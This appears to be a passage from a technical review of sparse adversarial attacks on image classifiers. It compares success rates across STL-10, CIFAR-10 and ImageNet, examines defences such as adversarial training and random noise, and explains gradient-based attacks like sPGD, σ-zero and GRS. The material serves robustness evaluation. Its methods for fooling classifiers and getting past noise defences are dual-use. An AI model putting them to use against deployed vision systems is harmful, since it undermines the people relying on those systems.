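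STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 and ImageNet about 1.28 million. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), a study of dense attacks, found that during training the loss gradients shrank on training images but grew on test images. If a small training set strengthens this effect, the STL-10 network could be unusually sensitive to changes in the test images that Vo and colleagues attacked, and STL-10 would look easier to attack than its resolution warrants. Vo and colleagues didn't vary the amount of training data, so the size of this effect is unknown.

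The targeted results on CIFAR-10 stop at 500 queries and those on STL-10 start at 1,000, so the two datasets cannot be compared at the same number of queries. STL-10 and ImageNet both have results at 4,000 queries and, from a smaller ImageNet experiment, at 2,000. At 0.4% of the pixels, the gap between them was even wider at 2,000 queries, with success rates of 85.0% on STL-10 and 33.2% on ImageNet.

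Two other differences are less serious. First, the ImageNet attacks used five random target classes per image, while the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 attacks used every wrong class. Random targets add noise but no bias, and the standard error of the 57.3% figure is at most about 3.5 points, far less than the gap to STL-10.

BruSLeAttack also started with a swap rate of 0.15 in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, but 0.05 on ImageNet. Changing the rate to 0.10 or 0.20 on CIFAR-10 lowered the success rate by at most 1.9 points. Nearby settings on ImageNet also gave similar results, so tuning the attack separately for each dataset can't explain gaps of 30 points.

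The results on the three datasets are good evidence that an attacker needs to change more pixels on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, but not that higher resolution is the reason. The results also don't show whether higher resolution raises or lowers the share of pixels needed, because the number of classes and the choice of network could each produce differences as large as the ones observed.

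### Studies that change the resolution itself

Several studies have resized the same images instead of comparing datasets, but they used dense attacks. In the most thorough, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank the images in three collections to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels and trained separate networks at each size. The collections contain vegetable seeds (15 classes), dishes of food (30 classes) and computer-generated pictures to be matched to one of ten image generators. With four sizes, four architectures and four types of training or defence, they trained 64 networks per collection.

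The researchers then used a white-box gradient attack to search for the smallest successful change to each image. They measured the change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per colour value, and recorded the MSE at which 90% of the attacks succeeded. As image size rose from 64×64 to 400×400, this MSE for the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold for the food images and more than twentyfold for the generated pictures. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as resolution increases.

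That conclusion depends on averaging the squared change over the image. A 400×400 image has 39 times as many colour values as a 64×64 one, so the total squared change can rise while the average falls. The table gives both the total and the average for ResNet-50, calculated from the published MSE values. "Robust" means the model's training included attacked images.

| Task and network | Average squared change, 64×64 to 400×400 | Total squared change |
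|---|---|---|
| Food, ordinary | falls 7.8-fold | rises 5.0-fold |
| Food, robust | falls 5.6-fold | rises 7.0-fold |
| Image generators, ordinary | falls 132-fold | falls 3.4-fold |
| Image generators, robust | falls 235-fold | falls 6.0-fold |

The two measures correspond to stating a pixel budget as a count or as a share of the image. If every changed pixel changes by the same amount, the total squared change is proportional to the number of changed pixels, and the average is proportional to their share. On the food images, larger pictures needed more total change but less per pixel. When the task was to tell image generators apart, larger pictures needed less by both measures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a network relies on weaker cues, as it probably does in the image-generator task.

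In their targeted attacks, reaching a chosen label took only modestly more distortion than reaching any wrong label, and the gap narrowed as the images grew while the number of classes stayed the same. If sparse attacks behave similarly, targeted attacks on ImageNet are much harder than untargeted ones because it has a thousand classes, not because its images are large.

Earlier studies found less regular effects of image size. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but under every attack except one, it also fell when they became too small. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) resized ImageNet photographs to 56×56, 112×112 and 224×224 and tested defences that clean up the image before classification. The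 larger images were more robust to small changes, but accuracy on them dropped faster as the permitted change grew.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) tested the same trained networks on images ranging from 192×192 to 384×384. When the attack could change each colour value by up to a fixed amount, all the networks were most robust at 256×256 or 288×288, above the size used in training. For attacks bounded in Euclidean distance, higher resolution improved robustness only marginally when the permitted distance grew in proportion to the image's side length, which keeps the change per pixel constant. Because the networks were not retrained for each size, the experiment measures how robust a trained network is at unfamiliar image sizes.

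A larger image may also contain more detail, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* separates the effect of detail from that of pixel count. When CIFAR-10 images were artificially enlarged, networks trained without protection became more vulnerable as the number of pixels grew. Networks trained against attacks had a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every size, as if they first shrank the images back to their original size. When larger photographs were shrunk instead, training against attacks worked much better on the full-size photographs because they contained more real detail.

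### An experiment for sparse attacks

None of these studies limits the number of changed pixels or queries. To isolate the effect of resolution on sparse attacks, researchers could shrink ImageNet photographs from ten classes to 32×32, 96×96 and 224×224, and also to 384×384 where the originals are large enough. At each size, they would train the same architecture several times from scratch, then attack only images that all the networks classify correctly, with the same target classes throughout. Repeating this with 100 classes would measure the effect of class count separately.

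Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack should run at equal pixel counts and at equal shares of the image, with the full curve of success rate against queries reported up to a common limit, such as 50,000 queries. Sparse-RS would need separate runs for the shorter budgets because its swap sizes depend on the query limit. A second set of images, shrunk to 32×32 and enlarged again, would show whether any effect comes from the number of pixels or from the extra detail.

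If a network first averages each 7×7 block of a 224×224 image, an attacker has to recolour all 49 pixels of a block to reproduce the effect of one pixel at 32×32, so the required pixel count rises 49-fold and the share of the image stays the same. If a single extreme pixel has the same effect at every image size, the count stays the same and the share falls 49-fold. The count needed for 90% success rises 15-fold, from 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 to 300 on ImageNet, which is between these two cases. However, that increase also includes the effects of 990 extra classes, a different network and 16 times as many queries.

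## Robust models and attacks that use gradients

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, because anyone can submit the altered image and see the wrong label. If an attack fails, an example may still exist, because the search may have run out of queries or become stuck on a poor set of pixels when a different set of the same size would have worked.

Let e_i(k) be 1 if any change of at most k pixels makes the network mislabel image i, and 0 otherwise. An attack can succeed only where such a change exists, so s_i(k, Q) ≤ e_i(k) for every image, and therefore

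ASR(k, Q) ≤ (1/n) Σ e_i(k), where the sum runs over the n images.

The right-hand side is the true share of vulnerable images. The measured success rate is a lower bound on it, and the gap can be large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports 100-pixel attacks on XCiT-S12, a transformer trained against dense attacks. After 10,000 queries of Sparse-RS, the network still classified 340 of 1,000 photographs correctly. Only 147 survived the ensemble sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), and 117 survived both the ensemble and Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Sparse-RS therefore missed a successful change for at least 223 of the 340 images. On a standard ResNet-50, 17 images survived Sparse-RS and three survived the ensemble.

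Running more attacks can only raise the lower bound, so an upper bound requires a proof. Certified defences provide one for some images by guaranteeing that changing up to k pixels will not alter the label.

### Three defences on ImageNet

Vo and colleagues attacked three defended ImageNet classifiers with up to 5,000 queries per image. Two of the defences are forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns to label attacked images correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters each batch of training images by taking repeated small steps along the gradient and pulling the result back within a fixed limit. One network was trained with a limit on the change to each colour value (l∞), and the other with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole change (l2).

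Qin and colleagues introduced the third defence, Random Noise Defense (RND), in 2021 to counter black-box attacks. It adds fresh random noise to every submitted image, so two queries with the same image return slightly different scores. RND does not change how the model is trained.

The table gives the network's accuracy after the attack, as a percentage of the images it classified correctly before the attack. Sparse-RS is listed first and BruSLeAttack second.

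| Defence | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 60 pixels | 80 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 / 24.0 | 13.2 / 6.8 | 7.6 / 2.6 | 5.2 / 1.0 | 4.6 / 1.0 |
| l∞ training | 43.8 / 42.2 | 26.8 / 24.4 | 19.0 / 18.4 | 16.6 / 14.8 | 12.2 / 11.8 |
| l2 training | 89.8 / 88.4 | 81.2 / 79.2 | 75.8 / 73.8 | 71.4 / 69.2 | 68.4 / 66.4 |
| RND | 90.8 / 85.0 | 82.2 / 72.6 | 73.6 / 61.0 | 64.8 / 51.4 | 56.8 / 42.6 |

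BruSLeAttack's figures for undefended networks are slightly lower than the paper's untargeted results imply, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison with the defended networks.

With a budget of 100 pixels, the attack failed on 11.8% of the attacked images for the l∞-trained model (about 7% of all test images) and on 66.4% for the l2-trained model (about 38% of all test images).

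This difference may come from the limits used in training. An l∞ limit of a few colour levels never lets a black pixel turn white, so l∞ training includes nothing like a sparse attack. Under a Euclidean limit, PGD can concentrate the change in a few pixels. For example, a limit of 3 allows three pixels to turn from black to white, since each adds 3 to the squared length, which can reach 9.

A limit on the sum of all absolute changes (l1) favours concentrated changes even more. On CIFAR-10, with 16 pixels and 500 queries, BruSLeAttack failed on 26.4% of images against an l∞-trained network, 43.8% against an l2-trained one and 55.9% against one trained with Fast-EG-l1, an l1 method. Vo and colleagues suggest that l1 training may help because sparse changes lie within the l1 limit. However, a limit of 12 covers every possible change only up to four pixels, so some 16-pixel changes exceed it.

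The small query budget also accounts for much of the 55.9%. In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) attacked what appears to be the same network with 20 pixels and far longer searches. Sparse-RS failed on 32% of the correctly classified images, and sparse-AutoAttack failed on 22%.

### How noise misleads a search

Random noise in the scores makes the comparisons that every score-based attack relies on less reliable. Suppose each margin reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a swap truly lowers the margin by 0.02. If the attack reads the margin once before the swap and once after it, the second reading is lower only 61% of the time. For a swap that raises the margin by 0.02, the second reading is still lower 39% of the time.

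Sparse-RS also stores the loss of its current image and doesn't measure it again. If the stored value was low by chance, the attack rejects real improvements until a new candidate's measured loss is also low by chance.

RND doesn't remove adversarial examples from the network. It doesn't alter the weights, and its noise has to be weak enough for the network to recognise ordinary photographs, so fifty pixels of extreme colour would probably still fool the network. The results in the table fit this explanation. With 100 pixels, BruSLeAttack fooled the network on 71 more of the 500 images than Sparse-RS did under RND, but on only two more under l∞ training. BruSLeAttack's pixel counts accumulate over many queries, which may average out some of the noise.

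An attacker can also deliberately average several readings of each candidate image. Averaging five would raise the 61% in the example to 74% but take five times as many queries, so a limit of 5,000 queries would cover 1,000 candidates. Without noise, BruSLeAttack needed only 1,000 queries to fool the undefended ResNet-50 on 92.2% of images with a 100-pixel budget. Under RND, it fooled the network on 57.4% with 5,000 single readings. Averaging wouldn't remove all the noise, so the success rate would fall short of 92.2%, but it could well exceed 57.4%.

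RND can still be useful against an outside attacker, who has to make the extra queries. But its 42.6% accuracy measures how hard the search is under noise, and is weak evidence of how many images have a successful change.

### Sparse projected gradient descent

A score-based query gives an attacker one number to minimise, while a backward pass, which requires access to the whole model, gives the gradient of the loss for all 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet photograph. But a sparse attack must also choose which pixels to change, and that choice has no gradient because each pixel is either changed or left alone.

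Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), which Zhong and Liu describe, stores a colour change and a selection score for every pixel. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Select the k pixels with the highest scores and apply their stored colour changes.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the altered image.
3. Move the stored changes by a fixed step in the direction that raises the network's loss, keeping every colour valid.
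4. Adjust the selection scores in the direction that the gradient favours.
5. If the same k pixels have stayed selected for three iterations, draw new random scores.

Step 4 needs a slope for the selection, but this slope is usually zero because a slight change to the scores usually leaves the top k the same. sPGD instead uses the slope of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, at each score.

The attack has two versions, which differ in step 3. The projected version updates the colours of only the selected pixels, while the unprojected version updates those of all pixels, so a newly selected pixel already has an updated colour. Zhong and Liu consider the projected version better at refining a solution and the unprojected one better at exploring. Either can be much stronger than the other. With 50 pixels on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the projected version failed on 3.7% of images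 and the unprojected one on 21.9%, but the unprojected version was stronger on all but one of Zhong and Liu's l2-trained CIFAR-10 networks.

Sparse-AutoAttack therefore runs both versions before Sparse-RS, which doesn't depend on gradients and can still succeed when they point the wrong way.

### A smooth count of changed values

σ-zero, the attack of Cinà and colleagues, has no selection step. It makes the number of changed colour values smooth enough to have a slope by replacing the count with

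Σ δ² / (δ² + 0.001),

where δ is the change to one colour value and the sum runs over all of them. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, so the sum is close to the number of large changes.

The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of colour values, plus a penalty that applies while the label is correct. When it applies, the penalty is at least 1, and the other term never exceeds 1, so fooling the network takes priority. Once the label is wrong, the attack tries to reduce the number of changes until the label becomes correct again.

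Gradient steps leave many tiny changes, so σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises when the network is fooled and falls when it is not. In an ablation by Cinà and colleagues, the smooth count without the threshold changed every colour value slightly, so the sparsity depends on the threshold.

On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with the fixed-budget attacks at 100 colour values. On the network that was hardest to fool, the robust error was 78.8% for σ-zero, 66.3% for the better version of sPGD and 45.9% for Sparse-RS, which had only 2,000 queries, a fifth of its usual limit. A white-box attack, which starts from an already misclassified image, nearly matched σ-zero on an ordinary ResNet-18 at 50 colour values (93.2% compared with 95.9%), but it took 232 seconds per image, while σ-zero took about one.

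σ-zero loses part of its advantage when budgets are counted in pixels, because it minimises the number of colour values changed. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, it still failed on fewer images than Sparse-RS for all four robust ImageNet networks, with a budget of 50 pixels and 10,000 iterations or queries for each attack.

### Why the gradient misjudges a full pixel change

A gradient gives the slope of the margin at the current image, and a sparse attack often has to move a pixel all the way from one end of the colour range to the other. Suppose that changing one colour value by v changes the margin by

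−0.2v + 0.3v².

At v = 0 the slope is −0.2, so the gradient predicts that a full change (v = 1) will lower the margin by 0.2, but the margin rises by 0.1. For v = 0.1, the predicted change in the margin is −0.02 and the true change is −0.017, so the gradient predicts the effect of small steps well.

The paper turns this into a general bound. Let λ be the fastest rate at which the gradient at a pixel can change as the pixel's colour moves. After the colour has moved a distance s, the slope can be wrong by at most λs. Adding up these errors along a path of length d gives at most λd²/2. For a pixel with C channels, d² is at most C, so

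|true change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λC/2.

In the example, C = 1 and λ = 0.6, so the maximum error is 0.3, exactly the gap between −0.2 and +0.1. A dense attack that moves each colour value by 4 of 255 levels has a bound about 4,000 times smaller for each pixel, which is why the same gradients work so well for that attack.

λ is unknown for a real network, so the researchers measured the errors directly. They stopped searches before step 1,000 and tested single pixel changes with a forward pass. On the robust ResNet-18 from Salman and colleagues, they took the 0.1% of unselected pixels with the largest predicted benefit, about 50 per image. The gradient predicted that adding one of them would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the margin rose by 0.020. On the Wong ResNet-50, the prediction was a fall of 0.079 and the result a rise of 0.053. The pixels with the steepest gradients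 were also those where the gradient was least reliable.

The gradient predicted the effect of removing a pixel already in the set much better than the effect of adding a new one. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation between predicted and true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

GRS uses the gradient to propose swaps and the true margin to decide whether to keep them. It starts from k random pixels with random colours and repeats these steps:

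1. For each pixel outside the set, predict how far its best extreme colour would lower the margin. For each pixel inside, estimate how much it currently contributes.
2. Draw pixels to add, with a mild preference for those that look most useful, and pixels to drop, with a stronger preference for those that contribute least.
3. Set each channel of a new pixel to 1 if the gradient predicts that raising it will lower the margin, and to 0 otherwise.
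4. Run the network on the new image. If the margin is lower, keep the swap and use the gradient at the new image. If not, go back.

The strength of the preferences depends on a temperature T. The attack draws each pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations above the average. GRS uses T = 4 to add pixels, which makes a pixel four standard deviations above average 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. It uses T = 1 to drop pixels, which raises that factor to 55. A very high temperature would make the choice uniform, as in Sparse-RS.

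On the two networks used for tuning, GRS left 7.4% and 7.8% of images unbroken with 50 pixels. Lowering the temperature for adding pixels to 1 raised these figures to 13.0% and 11.0%, because the attack kept proposing the same few pixels, whose gradients were misleading. GRS also does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted another swap. Without this rule, the share of unbroken images was 1.1 to 2.0 percentage points higher on the three robust convolutional networks.

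Keeping only the swaps that actually improve the attack has by far the largest effect on GRS's success rate. With 50 pixels on XCiT, GRS failed on 26.4% of images, while a version that accepted every swap failed on 43.7%. sPGD also accepts every step, so it cannot reject a bad step when the gradient is wrong.

The gradient is less useful for choosing colours. On ImageNet, the colour it indicated was the best of the eight corners in only 15% to 23% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

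### Results on five ImageNet networks

The next table gives percentage robust accuracy on 1,000 validation images, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. Every attack had 10,000 iterations or queries, and the sPGD column gives the result for the stronger version in each row. The last column counts only images that survived both sAA and GRS. All the networks except the standard ResNet-50 were trained against l∞ attacks.

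| Network | k | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | sAA and GRS together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 20 | 23.9 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| | 100 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Salman ResNet-18 | 20 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| | 50 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| | 100 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Salman ResNet-50 | 20 | 27.2 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 20.3 | 16.9 |
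| | 50 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| | 100 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Wong ResNet-50 | 20 | 21.4 | 17.9 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| | 50 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| | 100 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| XCiT-S12 | 20 | 48.0 | 51.2 | 46.1 | 44.6 | 42.9 |
| | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 | 23.4 |
| | 100 | 15.8 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 14.5 | 11.7 |

The pixel budget affects which type of attack is stronger. Sparse-RS beats sPGD on all four convolutional networks with 20 pixels, but sPGD beats Sparse-RS on all five networks with 100. Raising the budget from 50 to 100 pixels nearly halves XCiT's robust accuracy under sPGD but lowers it by only 6.3 points under Sparse-RS.

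GRS is never more than 1.2 points behind the ensemble and needs less than half the ensemble's maximum computation. The two still break some different images. On the Salman ResNet-18 with 100 pixels, each left 13 images unbroken, but only four survived both, so running either attack alone would have more than tripled the count of apparently robust images.

These results also change how Sparse-RS ranks among sparse attacks. In 2022, Croce and colleagues reported that untargeted Sparse-RS outperformed even the white-box attacks they tested. It still outperforms PGD0, one of those attacks. With 50 pixels on the standard ResNet-50, PGD0 left 48.2% of images unbroken, compared with 5.3% for Sparse-RS. Gradients were little help to attacks that handled the pixel limit badly.

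The newer white-box attacks handle it much better. GRS beat Sparse-RS in 14 of the table's 15 rows, including by 19.5 points on XCiT with 100 pixels. GRS used three times as much computation, and the table doesn't show how much of its lead would remain if both attacks used the same amount. This matters little for measuring robustness, because any image that GRS breaks and Sparse-RS doesn't would be wrongly counted as robust if only Sparse-RS were used.

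### Networks trained against sparse attacks

Gradient attacks can also miss adversarial examples that other attacks find. Zhong and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks on images that sPGD had attacked for 20 iterations. Their sAT method trains the network to label the attacked images correctly. Their sTRADES method trains it to label the clean images correctly and penalises differences between its outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image.

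The table gives robust accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set with 20 pixels. The sPGD column again shows the stronger version.

| Training | Clean accuracy | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l∞ (DM) | 92.4% | 9.9% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| l2 (DM) | 95.2% | 12.0% | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| l1 (Fast-EG-l1) | 76.2% | 18.1% | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| PGD0 with TRADES | 90.0% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
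| sAT | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

sPGD failed on three quarters of the images when attacking sAT, but Sparse-RS broke more than half of those, so sPGD alone overstates sAT's robustness. Training against a gradient attack can make a network's gradients misleading without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured rank correlations of −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES between the predicted and true benefit of adding a pixel. On these networks, the pixels ranked highest by the gradient tend to be worse than average.

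Some of the protection seems real. With sTRADES, 56.3% of 2,000 test images survived both the ensemble and GRS, far more than with any network in that comparison trained against dense attacks. A stronger attack could still lower this figure.

In the table, Sparse-RS was stronger than sPGD on all four of Zhong and Liu's l∞-trained networks but weaker on all four l2-trained ones. If ImageNet networks behave the same way, a gradient attack would probably find many adversarial examples that BruSLeAttack missed on the l2-trained ImageNet network, which still classified 66.4% of its images correctly under that attack. The 11.8% for the l∞-trained network is likely to be closer to its true robust accuracy, if only because so few images are left to break.

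### Limits of Gradient-guided Random Search

The ensemble was significantly stronger than GRS on one l2-trained CIFAR-10 network and on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 100 pixels, so GRS can't fully replace it. The researchers also chose three of the attack's settings from nine variants, using only two ImageNet networks and images separate from the evaluation set. The gains were similar on the evaluation images, including on two robust networks that weren't used to choose the settings, but the gain on the standard ResNet-50 was smaller and not significant.

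The theory covers only part of the attack's behaviour. Its error bound applies to a single step and assumes that gradients change smoothly, but networks built from the common ReLU unit are smooth only in pieces. The paper also doesn't explain why GRS left fewer images unbroken than Sparse-RS on sTRADES (58.0% against 61.4%), even though the gradient was no help there in choosing individual pixels or colours.

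GRS also needs the model's gradients, so an attacker who sees only scores can't run it. The GRS results show that successful changes exist for many more images than Sparse-RS found, but not how many queries such an attacker would need to find them.
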